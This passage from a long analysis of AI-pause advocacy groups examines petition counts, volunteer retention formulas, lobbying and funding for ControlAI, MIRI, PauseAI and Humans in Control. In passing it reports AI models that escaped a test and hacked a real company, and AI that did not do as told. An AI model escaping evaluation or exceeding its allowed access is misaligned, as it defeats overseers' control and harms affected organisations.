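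If a count appears, dividing it by 300 million will understate the share of people who signed, because someone who follows four of the channels is in the total four times. Rebecca Zamolo and Matt Slays, for example, are a married couple who appear in each other's videos. Their channels have 32 million subscribers between them, and many of those are surely the same people. The correction is simple:

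share of people who signed = signatures × k ÷ total subscriptions

Here k is the average number of these channels that each person follows. Suppose the pledge had 300,000 signatures, which is 0.1% of 300 million subscriptions. If k were 1.5, the audience would be 200 million people and the true share would be 0.15%. Since k can't be less than 1, 0.1% is a lower bound, provided every signer follows at least one of the channels. Signers who follow none of them, such as some who heard of the pledge on the news, would lower the real rate among subscribers.

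The size of the audience is also misleading because most subscribers won't see any particular video. If the creators' appeals got 10 million views and 0.8% of viewers signed, about the share who may have written to lawmakers after the Siliconversations videos, the campaign would collect 80,000 signatures. That would be an excellent result, but it would equal only 0.027% of 300 million. If a quarter of the signers were American and spread evenly over the country, each member of the House would receive about 46 names. When ControlAI emails its list, perhaps six people write to each member, but congressional staff would probably give a personal letter more weight than a signature under someone else's words.

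Many of the subscribers also can't do much for the campaign. The form accepts people from almost every country, but signatures from India or Brazil have little influence in Washington or Brussels. Several of the channels make videos for families and children, and children can't vote. Views per signature for each channel would be far more useful than the combined total. They might show that MinuteEarth, with 3.3 million subscribers, brings in more adults than a gaming channel five times its size.

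The creators signed for various reasons. Joseph's Machines mentions the AI models that escaped a test in July 2026 and hacked a real company. Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment and worries about critical thinking and creativity, and Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. The site begins with fake content, scams and artists competing with copies of themselves, and works up to human extinction. This range of concerns should make the pledge easier to sign. If creators make the appeal for free, when a sponsor would pay tens of thousands of dollars for it, the campaign also reaches people very cheaply. But the form has no question about what worries signers, so a group that later invited them to a meeting about extinction wouldn't know how many had signed because of deepfakes.

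Anyone who signs sees a link headed "What to do next". The share of signers who follow it, and the share of those who then finish a task, would be better measures of the pledge's value than the number of signatures. Team Human could track both quite easily.

### "Do not accept" and the missing argument

In December 2025, MIRI (2025) expected to produce less new content in the coming year and to help others raise the alarm with its existing material. It also wanted to respond more to the news and reach new audiences. By November 2026, it had made a film with the agency Don't Panic and planned to show it in cinemas and run outdoor adverts in New York.

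The website imitates the terms and conditions that people accept without reading. Visitors have supposedly agreed to its terms by using AI companies' products, or just by living in the same world. The terms are that the companies don't understand how their systems work, that they keep breaking their safety commitments, and that AI "will very likely kill everyone". The site gives evidence next to each term. At the end, visitors can add their names to tell the companies that they do not accept the terms.

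The form requires an email address so that MIRI can count each person once, and the site shows a running total. Judging how well the campaign's film works also requires knowing how many people saw it. The film's effect will be especially hard to measure in cinemas, because people who see it as an advert before a feature have to remember the campaign's name for two hours before looking it up.

The film drew criticism as soon as it came out. In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, rcc (2026) welcomed the campaign but doubted that it would convince anyone new to the subject. The film says that superintelligence threatens everything people love, but it doesn't explain why or say what superintelligence is. rcc thought some viewers might connect the word with President Trump's "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI.

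rcc had no objection to emotion. An emotional advert normally shows something bad that is happening, makes the viewer feel how bad it is, and then asks for help in stopping it. Here the feelings are about human extinction and the request is to stop superintelligence, and the film never connects the two. All the emotion can do, in rcc's view, is persuade people that extinction is bad, which they already believed. Viewers have to go to the website for the actual argument. rcc asked whether anyone would visit a site because an advert told them that scientists were trying to kill them.

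Caleb Biddulph replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know from films like *The Terminator* that AI might kill everyone, so the advert doesn't have to introduce these ideas. He wrote that people who enjoy intellectual arguments have many ways into the subject, while others respond better to an appeal that starts with feeling and explains later. rcc answered that most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about made-up answers, which makes the Terminator seem very far away.

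Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because people in this culture use advertising to communicate about issues they care about. Without adverts about AI risk, the public may conclude that hardly anyone is worried. Herd also argued that the basic idea is intuitive, since companies say they want to build something smarter than people, and the news has already covered AI that didn't do as it was told.

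Forum readers voted rcc's comment up as worth reading but on balance disagreed with it. Their disagreement is weak evidence about the film, because regular LessWrong readers can fill in the missing argument themselves, which makes it hard for them to judge how the film looks to someone new to the subject.

rcc seems right about the film's logic, but that doesn't settle whether it works as an advert. The film needs to make people curious enough to look up the site, and the site does say plainly that AI could kill everyone. Its evidence includes a 2023 statement that more than 700 researchers and public figures signed. That shows that serious people believe in the danger, though it doesn't explain how an AI would kill anyone. Still, the most successful video in ControlAI's records spent its time on one simple action, and sending viewers elsewhere for the reasons adds a step at which many will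 leave.

MIRI is well placed to find out because its form records each signer's town. It could compare signatures per resident in New York with those in similar cities that have no posters. It could also test rcc's criticism directly by showing two versions of the film, one with a sentence explaining why superintelligence might lead to extinction, and counting how many viewers of each sign. Answers to the optional question about why people don't accept would also help. If most are about jobs, the film has recruited people without conveying its main point.

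### Why PauseAI's statement drew fewer signatures

PauseAI published a statement similar to the Future of Life Institute's, but far fewer people signed it. The commenter from CeSIA suspected the group's reputation was the reason, while Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, blamed its low reach. He treated the total number of signatures and the number of famous signers as separate questions.

Fournes attributes the total number of signatures to money. The institute's $17 million in 2024 was at least 85 times PauseAI's average spending of under $200,000 a year. He doesn't give a count for PauseAI's statement, but its petition for the India summit allows a rough comparison. The petition had just over 1,000 signatures a few days before the summit, and the Statement has about 134 times as many. PauseAI later spoke of thousands, and at 2,000 the ratio would be 67. So PauseAI may have done about as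 well for its size. The institute spends most of its budget on other things, and the two texts asked for different things, but the comparison gives no sign that PauseAI's name puts the general public off.

Fournes's explanation for the missing celebrities and scientists is less convincing. He says PauseAI has a less developed network, which again comes down to resources. He also says that people like Yoshua Bengio, who did sign the institute's Statement, deliberately stay away from PauseAI's advocacy. He accepts that this could be described as advocacy having lower status than research, which means he concedes a good part of the critic's point. Reach and reputation also affect each other. News agencies covered the Statement because Prince Harry and Nobel laureates had signed it, and the coverage brought in people who had never heard of the institute. If prominent people avoid PauseAI because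 of how it looks, it loses reach too, and more money would solve only part of the problem.

On the other hand, some mainstream organizations are willing to appear alongside PauseAI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which includes a prohibition on superintelligence like the one in the Statement, carries PauseAI's logo with those of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. But PauseAI is one of about forty endorsers, and a union may be happy to share a list with a protest group without wanting to sign that group's own petition. To separate the explanations, researchers could show people the same text, with PauseAI's name on it for a randomly chosen half and the institute's for the rest. Since everyone would see the text, any difference in the share who signed would come from the name.

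Fournes also thinks signatures are the wrong measure, because PauseAI wants people who "start owning the issue and moving their social network". The critic had compared PauseAI with ControlAI and the School for Moral Ambition, co-founded by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman. Fournes replied that Bregman started with a large following and that ControlAI has about ten times PauseAI's budget. He called their work "shallower" than PauseAI's, but said he didn't mean this as an insult. He cited a CeSIA survey as evidence that a large sympathetic public already exists, and concluded that the next step is to organise it.

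Fournes's claim about social networks can be tested. PauseAI could ask everyone who fills in its form who told them about the group, and signature campaigns could give each signer a personal link to pass on. After six months, both could count how many people each volunteer or signer had brought in and how many of those newcomers were doing regular work. If Fournes is right, a volunteer should bring in many more active people than a signer does. The difference would also have to be big enough to justify the hours of somebody's time that a volunteer takes, compared with a few seconds for a signature.

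Signature campaigns have an advantage in numbers. If one in a thousand of the Statement's signers became a volunteer, that would be 134 people, more than the hundred or so volunteers PauseAI listed on its roadmap. Nobody knows whether the actual rate is higher or lower. The institute could find out by choosing 2,000 signers at random, having volunteers phone half of them with an invitation to a local meeting, and sending the other half its usual emails. Comparing how many in each half were still active six months later would show whether personal contact can turn signers into volunteers, or whether the people who become volunteers were unusually committed from the start.

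## Local groups in the United States: PauseAI US and Humans in Control

PauseAI US and Humans in Control rely on personal contact from the start. Both look for people willing to lead a local group and expect those leaders to recruit most of the other volunteers.

PauseAI US, which is legally separate from the international federation, had three employees in mid-2026. It campaigns for an international treaty to pause the most advanced AI. It expects to do most of its good even if no treaty is signed, by getting people used to the idea of a pause so that milder safety laws become easier to pass. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, wants AI safeguards to matter in the 2028 presidential election.

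| | PauseAI US | Humans in Control |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term goal | a treaty to pause the most advanced AI | a verifiable agreement that nobody develops superintelligence without strong evidence that people can control it |
| Main targets | members of Congress | presidential candidates |
| Where it builds | 25 states so far | states that vote early in the primaries, plus remote work |
| Published counts | more than 50 groups founded, 194 meetings with lawmakers, more than 5,000 calls and emails | presentations in "several states" |

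### Finding and training group leaders

PauseAI US advertised for volunteer group leaders on an effective altruism forum, where many readers already worry about AI. It wanted people who knew something about AI governance and could give 5 to 10 hours a week. The role was open to anyone from undergraduates with a few months of campus organising to people with decades of campaign experience. Students could also apply for a summer internship with similar duties and regular workshops.

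This is a lot to ask. PauseAI UK's core volunteers give more than three hours a month, and an American group leader is supposed to give at least that much every week. If 50 groups each had a leader giving five to ten hours a week, they would contribute 250 to 500 hours, about as much as six to twelve full-time employees. That explains how an organisation with three employees can try to work in 25 states. But the leaders need support, and a weekly one-hour call with each of them would take 50 hours, more than one employee's working week.

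The leaders run events, collect petition signatures and set up meetings between constituents and their representatives. One talked to people waiting in line at a music festival, and other organisers immediately planned to do the same. Another ran a stall with "AI" on the banner. Passers-by asked whether the stall was for or against AI, and many signed the petition as soon as they heard it was against. Signatures given that quickly show that people dislike AI, but not that they would support a treaty or come to a meeting. A third organiser followed up with his representative's office for weeks until he persuaded it.

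The international PauseAI's guide to local organising includes a sample campaign that asks a representative and two senators to support a moratorium on developing the most advanced AI. The group would publish ten opinion pieces and letters in local newspapers, generate 50 phone calls and 50 letters from constituents, hold public events and meet with the congressional offices. The local organiser recruits volunteers and gives each of them part of this work. A small group could manage the 50 calls if ten people each rang all three offices and then rang two of them again.

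### Groups founded and groups still active

PauseAI US publishes the number of groups it has founded but not the number that still meet. The published number would still include a group that stopped after two meetings because its leader moved away. The two numbers could differ a lot, since some of PauseAI's early groups elsewhere folded.

Around the time of its 2026 conference, PauseAI US had about 30 local groups and hoped to have about 75 by the end of the year. The figure of more than 50 groups is undated. If both figures count the same thing, the organisation added at least 20 groups within months. But if the 30 were active groups and the 50 includes every group it ever started, it may not have grown. Counting the groups that had held an event with at least five people in the past three months would settle this.

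Most of the 194 meetings with lawmakers were probably with staff, if PauseAI US counts visits like those made by one volunteer at the conference. The volunteer, a MIRI employee attending in a personal capacity, visited five congressional offices in two days. Nobody was available at one, and he spoke to staff at the other four. The only elected politician he met was Representative Veronica Escobar, who looked in briefly to say hello between votes. Meetings with staff are normal and can be useful, since staff advise members on what to support.

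The number of people who made the 5,000 calls and emails is even less clear. PauseAI US doesn't count calls and emails separately, which matters because calling takes more nerve than emailing, and the best experiment on lobbying state legislators, in Michigan, tested calls. In an earlier fundraising appeal, the group reported more than 1,000 calls, including about 500 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, and said these helped defeat the proposal. If all 500 had gone to the Senate, each senator would have received an average of five, which is unlikely to have decided the matter.

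According to that appeal, PauseAI US staff also had to talk supporters through several steps before they could call, and callers then had to report the call on a separate form. Some supporters gave up before calling, and others called but didn't report it, so their calls weren't counted. PauseAI US wanted a tool that would let people call from its website and record each call automatically, which should help with both problems.

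The 5,000 calls and emails average 100 for each of the 50 groups. PauseAI's sample campaign also adds up to 100, with 50 calls and 50 letters, so the total is about what PauseAI US would have if every group had run one such campaign. ControlAI has generated far more, with over 195,000 messages to American lawmakers, so the case for PauseAI US's groups has to be based on what their members do besides sending messages.

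### PauseCon in Washington

PauseAI US brought together most of what it offers volunteers at PauseCon, its 2026 conference in Washington. Participants made signs, heard from local organisers, attended a lobbying workshop, visited congressional offices and protested outside the Capitol. They came from places as far apart as New York, Boise and Anchorage.

The workshop taught volunteers to begin by asking each office to support a global treaty halting development of the most advanced AI, and asking the member of Congress to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. As a more moderate option, they could ask the office to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Volunteers whose representatives sat on relevant committees could also request a hearing.

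They also learned to answer the usual objections. They could say that China wouldn't want to lose control of AI either, and that the Cold War showed bitter enemies can make agreements. Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, the AI company from which ControlAI grew, advised them to say "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", because the Senate has to ratify a treaty. The MIRI employee thought Leahy's wording suited a think-tank expert better than a worried constituent, and "treaty" is also short enough to fit on a sign.

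Felix De Simone, the organising director, arranged meetings for at least sixty people. That is the best available figure for attendance at the conference, though it excludes anyone who came only for the talks or the protest. There is no published total for the meetings. If the sixty had gone in pairs and each pair had visited three offices, they would have held 90 meetings, nearly half of the 194 that PauseAI US reports for its whole history. One conference could therefore account for much of a total that seems to describe the regular work of 50 groups.

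Beginners got a lot of help in the meetings. In Escobar's office, the MIRI employee explained the technology and De Simone handled the policy. The volunteer thought this may have been his best meeting. The volunteer also saw a nervous young man go into his representative's office with shaking hands and come out delighted. These are only two cases, but they fit Han's findings on organising.

However, De Simone arranged the meetings himself, which is one of the hardest jobs. The MIRI employee agreed that central booking was the right choice for a conference but regretted getting so little practice at arranging meetings. A volunteer who speaks well in meetings but has never booked one still depends on the staff to do it. The most useful follow-up would be to count how many of the sixty arranged another meeting on their own within six months.

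The political effect of the meetings is also unclear. Staff asked good questions, but they may have done so because their job requires them to be polite. The volunteers from New Jersey mostly met Democrats, who had little influence over committees that Republicans controlled. Two of those volunteers made modest progress, coming away with possible introductions to at least two more offices.

The protest has no published headcount. Anthony Fleming, who leads the Washington group, organised it, and it had plenty of signs and speeches. Few passers-by paid attention, probably because Washington has so many protests. The protest seems to have done more for the people taking part. The MIRI employee had never been to one before and left more willing to attend another. If many others felt the same, the protest helped with retention, which matters more to a group of this size than being noticed by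 a few hundred tourists.

### Confrontation and the loss of allies

Some people in AI safety complain that the director of PauseAI US makes personal attacks on others in the field and drives away potential allies. Defenders say that confronting people who work at AI companies is part of an activist's job. This answers only part of the complaint, because someone can think activists should publicly challenge the companies' employees and still object to attacks on individuals, especially on safety researchers who don't work for those companies.

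PauseAI US is deliberately confrontational. In a talk at PauseCon, its director called for "moralizing, confrontational advocacy". The organisation refuses to work with AI companies because it thinks people who try to influence them from inside are too likely to end up serving the industry. Activists who believe a company is endangering everyone have an obvious reason to tell the people who build its products, and a group that worried about offending those people would find it hard to campaign against their work.

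The workshop, by contrast, taught volunteers to speak frankly but politely to congressional staff, avoid violence and obey the law, and it didn't encourage anyone to shout at people on social media. From arguments online, the MIRI employee had expected to disagree with PauseAI US more than he did, even after allowing for people being ruder there. This is mild evidence for the complaint, since the arguments had given him a worse impression of the group than its programme did. But he came anyway and left wanting to support it. Anyone put off for good would have stayed at home, so we can't tell from attendees' impressions how many allies the group has lost.

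Most of the public has probably never heard of this dispute, and someone signing a petition at a stall in Boise is unlikely to ask about it. People who already work on AI risk are the most likely to know. PauseAI US advertises to them for group leaders, and De Simone was glad to have one of them beside him in Escobar's office. So if the dispute does any damage, it would reduce the small supply of knowledgeable volunteers rather than the number of signatures.

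Some people may decline to join PauseAI US because they disagree with it about technical safety research, even if its director is polite to them. The group says that it cautiously supports some of this research. One critic called even that position "insane", because it treats research on making AI safe as suspect when such research might be badly needed. The MIRI employee replied that some work presented as safety research mainly makes AI more powerful.

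PauseAI US distinguishes confrontation from threats. When Stop AI, another protest group, named a person who it said had threatened AI companies, PauseAI US stated that it "does not work with StopAI" and never had, and stressed its commitment to nonviolence. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* adds that PauseAI had organised a protest with that person the year before. Groups in a small movement share many activists, so it is hard for one group to keep its reputation separate from another's.

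### Humans in Control and the snowflake model

Humans in Control presents itself quite differently. In its early appeal to donors, it talked about protecting children and families, and it put harmful content and misuse ahead of keeping humanity in control. By August 2026 it had three principles, which it explained to LessWrong readers (Humans in Control, 2026): AI should help people and not replace them, companies and governments should be responsible for harm, and nobody should build AI that people can't control.

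Gates came from AI safety rather than politics. According to *Vael Gates*, a profile by the research organisation FAR.AI, Gates had been a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and founded Arkose, a non-profit that supports machine-learning researchers interested in safety. On August 10, 2026, Jon Warnow took over as executive director. Warnow co-founded the climate campaign 350.org, helped organise the People's Climate March and has worked on congressional and presidential campaigns. Gates handed over the role because running a volunteer organisation for several years calls for that kind of experience.

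The organisation uses what it calls a "snowflake" model. Paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, and each leader recruits and leads a team. On a diagram, branches run from the staff at the centre to the leaders, and smaller branches grow from each leader. A new volunteer mainly deals with a leader who looks after perhaps five or ten people, so the staff don't have to know everyone.

PauseAI US also trains local leaders who recruit other people, so the two structures are more alike than the name suggests. What matters is whether team members go on to become leaders themselves. The formula for PauseAI's organisers needs one more term here, for the leaders whom staff train directly:

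leaders next quarter = leaders now × s × (1 + g) + c

As before, s is the share of leaders who stay, but here it is measured over a quarter. Each leader who stays develops g new leaders in that time, and staff train another c. Suppose staff start with no leaders and train ten every quarter (c = 10), and every four leaders who stay produce one more (g = 0.25). The table shows the results for different values of s.

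| Leaders who stay each quarter | Still leading after a year | Total leaders after two years | Total leaders after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 36 | 40 |
| 72% | 27% | 57 | 81 |
| 80% | 41% | 80 | 160 |
| 88% | 60% | 114 | 359 |

At 60% retention, the organisation has almost stopped growing after two years, because the ten leaders that staff train each quarter barely replace those who leave. At 80%, the leaders who stay develop just enough new ones to replace those who leave, so the ten trained by staff all add to the total. Above 80%, the number of leaders would keep rising even if staff stopped training anyone. If only staff trained leaders (g = 0), the organisation would never have more than 50 leaders at 80% retention.

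Retention makes much less difference over two years than over four. That is awkward for Humans in Control, which began in January 2026 and needs its teams by the first primaries in early 2028. If an organisation's staff trained 20 leaders a quarter and 60% stayed, it would have 72 by then, close to the 80 it would have if they trained ten a quarter and 80% stayed. Hiring more trainers might therefore help more before the primaries, while keeping volunteers would matter more afterwards.

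### Why it builds in early primary states

American parties choose their presidential candidates through a series of state elections, and the states that vote first get far more attention from candidates than their size suggests. Humans in Control wants volunteers in those states to go to campaign events and ask candidates of both parties what they would do about AI. Many candidates will still be working out their positions. Even a modest number of organised people can get noticed there, so these states are a sensible choice for a group that can't yet organise everywhere.

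The immediate aim is for whoever wins the 2028 presidential election to take serious executive action on AI in early 2029. A president directs federal agencies and leads international negotiations, so winning a president's support is a more direct route to a treaty than persuading members of the House one by one. The method works best when primaries are competitive, and both parties should have open contests because President Trump can't run again.

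A candidate's answer at a town hall is only a promise, like an MP's signature on ControlAI's statement, and the industry would put much more pressure on a president. Volunteers would have to remain organised after the election to remind the winner of that promise, which gives Humans in Control another reason to care whether they stay.

The larger difficulty is that the plan may take too long. Jacob Coxon warned in September that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027, before anyone votes in a primary. Gates wrote in November that the window for slowing AI down is probably short, but the plan doesn't reach its main goal until 2029. Humans in Control says it also supports efforts to get safeguards from the current Congress and administration, and that trained people could switch to another target if events overtake the plan. Local teams in general can switch targets, but those placed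 in early primary states lose part of their advantage if the decision comes before the primaries.

### The day of action and the tests of success

Humans in Control planned its first large test, a day of action called "AI Reality Check", for November 14, 2026. Volunteers in towns and cities across the country were to give a presentation on AI risks meant to move people from concern to action. No results appear to be public, so it isn't known how many places took part, how many people came or how many of them joined a team.

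Attendance would be only a first measure of the day's results. Suppose volunteers gave 40 presentations to 15 people each and a tenth of the 600 listeners signed up. If a quarter of those 60 people were still helping in February, the day would have brought in 15 volunteers. The result would be much better if 20 of the 40 presenters had also become regular team leaders. Giving a talk in one's own town is a responsibility, so developing presenters may matter more than recruiting listeners.

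Humans in Control has set itself harder tests than turnout. It accepts that forming teams and holding presentations shows only that people are willing to take part. It says it matters more whether volunteers stay, take on meaningful responsibility and build teams that keep going without close direction from staff. In August it thought it was too early to judge, but that it was "on a good path". These are the right tests, and they fit the formula fairly well. Whether volunteers stay is measured by s, and building new teams depends on g. Teams that run themselves also leave staff more time to train new leaders, which raises c.

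The organisation could measure all of them with little effort. It could list everyone leading a team on a given day and check the list every three months. To test independence, it could have staff stop attending a few teams' meetings and see whether those teams still met. PauseAI US could do the same with its 50 groups and then report how many are active.

Two of the risks Humans in Control lists are harder to measure. Like PauseAI, it may attract volunteers who care more about present harms than about losing control of AI, and they may press for policies that do nothing about that risk. It tries to connect the two concerns in its training and asks volunteers to accept common messages. It also wants support from both parties and finds that its language about families and accountability appeals to both, though it admits that its team isn't yet politically diverse.

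## Donations: who pays for pause campaigns

Training volunteer leaders and checking who stays takes paid staff. The money for those staff seems to have come mostly from grants and a few individuals who already followed AI risk closely. There is no public data on how much any of these groups received from people who first noticed the group in a viral video or news story. The best evidence is a handful of fundraising appeals and budgets, and a few donors' explanations of their gifts.

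### PauseAI US and the missed grant

In late 2024 PauseAI US applied to the main grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports work on AI risk, and got nothing. It had already received several of the fund's "speculation grants", which are awarded faster, ahead of a round, and had never needed to do much fundraising. It then said in a November appeal that it had enough money only until the end of the year, and asked for $150,000 to last until mid-2025 (PauseAI US, 2024).

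The group expected to spend $260,000 a year on salaries, $7,500 to $15,000 on events and about $24,000 on running costs. Salaries make up nearly nine-tenths of the total, which is just under $300,000, so an organisation like this can cut very little before it has to lay somebody off.

One person gave $90,000, or 60% of the target. The donor gave a single bitcoin directly rather than selling it first, which avoided British capital gains tax and made the gift about 32% larger. The donor was already impressed by the leaders of both PauseAI US and the international PauseAI, planned to give the international group a similar amount, and urged other people worth seven figures or more to do the same. The donor knew the field well, and nothing in their explanation suggests that a video or a protest prompted the gift.

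Readers of the appeal disagreed about what the fund's decision meant. One thought a rejection by an expert funder might be a reason for others not to give, but warned that relying too much on a few grantmakers could make the community miss good opportunities. Others suspected a conflict of interest, because Jaan Tallinn, who finances SFF, has invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, and a pause would presumably make such investments less valuable. But one commenter said Tallinn generally doesn't vote on the fund's grants. The earlier speculation grants also count somewhat against the suspicion, since they came through the same fund. Nobody in the discussion knew why the fund had turned down PauseAI US.

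Other careful donors came to a different conclusion from SFF. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), one individual's review of possible recipients, put PauseAI US among its top five candidates. It ranked ControlAI and the international PauseAI one level lower, as groups the donor would fund with a larger budget, and rated the Future of Life Institute as good but not short of funds.

PauseAI US also took part that year in a donation election on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes and charities that do the most good. Forum users vote on how to divide a pot of money. The group's director later recalled spending a great deal of time on readers' demanding questions. PauseAI US ranked very well but narrowly missed a share of the money, though some people who had read the discussion donated separately.

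She thought the effort had been worth her time financially, but maybe not "counterfactually", which presumably means the group might have raised as much without it. She stayed out of the next year's election, mainly because she had no time, but she had also stopped believing it was worth trying to persuade effective altruists. She thinks too many of them are attached to the AI companies, and that they will change their minds when a pause becomes popular, not when she out-argues them.

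Her account is openly angry and gives no total for the money the discussion raised, so it's hard to judge whether she was right to give up. The group survived its shortfall and found money to grow, even if effective altruists as a community had disappointed her. Its projected annual budget later rose to $440,000, about 50% more than in 2024, and the director hoped to raise $1 million in 2026.

### PauseAI's October deadline

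The international PauseAI had similar trouble in mid-2026, when Da Rui and Fournes warned that its money would run out in October. It had spent less than $600,000 since 2023. They set out what it could do at three levels of funding.

| Annual funding | What PauseAI would do with it |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | keep the executive team and hold two PauseCons a year at their current size |
| about $1 million | hire directors of operations, policy and fundraising and two regional organisers, give chapters real seed funding, and start more chapters in Asia |
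| about $3.5 million | have five regional organisers, public affairs staff in key places such as Britain and the EU, and a content team, increase support for chapters about tenfold, and run its first paid campaigns |

Even the survival budget is at least 50% more than PauseAI spent in an average year, partly because the group had only recently replaced its volunteer leadership with a paid one. Past spending also leaves out a lot of unpaid work. Fournes volunteered full-time for two years after a career in deep learning. Paying him a modest $50,000 a year would have added $100,000, equal to a sixth of everything PauseAI spent.

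The appeal suggests that PauseAI had depended on grants. Da Rui and Fournes wanted a fundraising director so that it would be "never again one grant away from closing". A group with thousands of small donors might shrink slowly when people lose interest, but one grantmaker's decision wouldn't close it.

PauseAI outlasted the deadline in some form, since it marched to Downing Street on November 21. But volunteers can march without paid staff, so this doesn't show that the executive team still had its funding. There appears to be no public statement about who covered the gap, if anyone did, or which of the three budgets PauseAI is now using. One reader of the appeal had asked what PauseAI was telling its chapter organisers about the deadline, and what would happen to their projects if the money ran out. The question was fair, because volunteers who build local groups would want to know whether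 the central team will be there in six months.

The deadline came only weeks after the surge of attention in September, so PauseAI has an unusually good chance to find out whether attention brings in money. If it published its monthly donations from July to November, excluding large grants, anyone could see whether donations rose with attention.

PauseAI UK depended on the same money. It costs about £100,000 a year to run, and PauseAI Global had paid all of it but could continue only until the end of June 2026. Under the new federal structure each chapter is supposed to raise its own funds, but the British one had never asked the public for donations. When it published its appeal in June, it had no money for July.

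The £100,000 comes to about £5,000 for each of the chapter's 20 or so core volunteers. This is a crude measure, since the money also paid for lobbying and work on conferences, but it shows that relying on volunteers still costs a significant amount.

PauseAI UK's review of its year describes one clear case of participation leading to a donation. Didier Coeurnelle, a volunteer, was so inspired by the first PauseCon, in London, that he initiated and funded the next one, in Brussels. This is only one case, but PauseAI has no equally clear example of a large gift that began with a video.

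### What small donors have given

PauseAI US also tried to raise money for software that would let supporters call lawmakers from its website. When last recorded, the appeal had raised $6,375 from nine supporters, an average of $708. The typical gift may have been much smaller. If one supporter gave $5,000, for example, the other eight gave about $172 each. The single bitcoin was worth 14 times as much as all nine gifts together.

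It's impossible to say whether nine donors is a poor result without knowing how many people saw the appeal. At M+R's typical rate for fundraising emails, a message to 18,000 people would bring in nine gifts. If only 900 people had seen the appeal, nine gifts would be an excellent result. Some of the donors may have found it while looking for projects to fund, without being on PauseAI US's mailing list, so the list's conversion rate can't be calculated from the total.

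PauseAI France has more than 100 paying members, which is the best sign of regular small-scale giving in any of these groups. Da Rui and Fournes call it the federation's first self-sustaining chapter, with staff on its own payroll. If 100 members gave €10 a month, the chapter would receive €12,000 a year, well short of a full-time salary in France. To cover €40,000 in staff costs, each would have to pay €400 a year. The chapter therefore probably has larger donors or grants as well, but da Rui and Fournes don't report the membership fee or any other sources of income.

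Paying members help a chapter beyond the fees they bring in. Someone who pays every month has made a small decision to stay, and if they cancel, the chapter learns straight away that it is losing a supporter.

The number of regular donors a group would need to live on small gifts is easy to calculate:

donors needed = annual budget ÷ (12 × average monthly gift)

The table applies this to the published budgets and funding goals. PauseAI UK's donors give in pounds and everyone else's in dollars.

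| Group and budget | Per year | Donors giving 10 a month | Donors giving 25 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI UK | £100,000 | about 830 | about 330 |
| PauseAI, survival | $300,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| PauseAI US | $440,000 | about 3,700 | about 1,500 |
| PauseAI, middle budget | $1 million | about 8,300 | about 3,300 |
| PauseAI, largest budget | $3.5 million | about 29,200 | about 11,700 |
| ControlAI, expansion | $50 million | about 417,000 | about 167,000 |

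PauseAI UK has perhaps 100 people who fairly reliably come to events. They would each have to give about £83 a month to fund the chapter by themselves. Covering PauseAI's survival budget would take more $10 donors than the roughly 2,000 people on its Discord server. ControlAI has by far the largest mailing list, but if all 200,000 subscribers gave $10 a month, it would still raise less than half of the $50 million it wants.

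Smaller costs are easier to cover. A separate appeal was for €21,000 to fund a stipend, an amount 175 people could cover by each giving €10 a month for a year.

The table also doesn't account for donors who stop giving. If a fifth of PauseAI's 2,500 donors cancelled each year, it would need 500 new ones a year to keep the same number. At M+R's rate, getting 500 gifts would take a million emails, or one a month for a year to a list of about 83,000 people, and most of those gifts would be one-off rather than monthly.

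Small donors could plausibly fund a national chapter, and perhaps PauseAI's central team after several years of work, but they can't save an organisation with four months of money left. A group in that position almost has to look for one rich donor, which is a good reason to start collecting small monthly gifts well before the next emergency.

### The case for giving them more

In the November 2026 survey, Gates said that grassroots advocacy is arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Many people wrongly assume that somebody else is paying for it. Gates also thinks that people who are used to having little money may hold back when they have a chance to do something ambitious, and that more funding would be useful within weeks.

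The survey consists mostly of summaries that the groups wrote about themselves, and nobody independently checked their claims. Gates founded Humans in Control and is hardly a neutral judge, but discloses all this and says that many of the views are lightly held.

The groups campaigning for a pause are small. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races*, an article for the news site Axios, that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on American races in the 2026 election cycle. That is at least 80 times what PauseAI spent in three years. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million on its own. This money supported candidates who favour regulation, a much broader cause than a pause, so donors evidently have plenty to give but prefer to spend it on elections.

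One of them, Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, said he started giving after he saw the early fundraising of Leading the Future, a political committee backed by AI executives and investors. He feared the committee would frighten politicians into silence, as he thought the crypto industry's money had done in 2024. Elections suit donors like him because they have an opponent, a deadline and a result. It is much harder to tell whether $100,000 spent on training organisers has achieved anything.

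Gates also has to show that another dollar would do more at a grassroots group than elsewhere, because a small budget doesn't prove that a group is underfunded. Fournes is more than 80% confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years with ten times its resources. That would be extraordinary value, but he is predicting his own organisation's success. His prediction would be easier to believe if PauseAI could show how many volunteers its last $100,000 had brought in and kept.

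The commenter from CeSIA, who knows PauseAI well, thought the group was "well worth funding" and that its closure would be a loss. He said PauseAI had publicly challenged prominent sceptics of AI risk in France on a tiny budget, which would have been difficult for a research organisation like his own. He thought it was probably true that PauseAI is among the very best uses of money in AI safety, but said he needed more time to consider the claim.

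### The case against

Some people who like PauseAI's strategy have decided not to donate. One commented on da Rui and Fournes's article that PauseAI was close to the best thing anyone could be doing, but that it didn't operate in the United States or China, where companies are building the most advanced AI. The commenter guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it started with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. PauseAI's Australian volunteers replied that Australia has good relations with the United States and trades heavily with China, and that a proposal from a non-aligned country would look less like surrender to either side.

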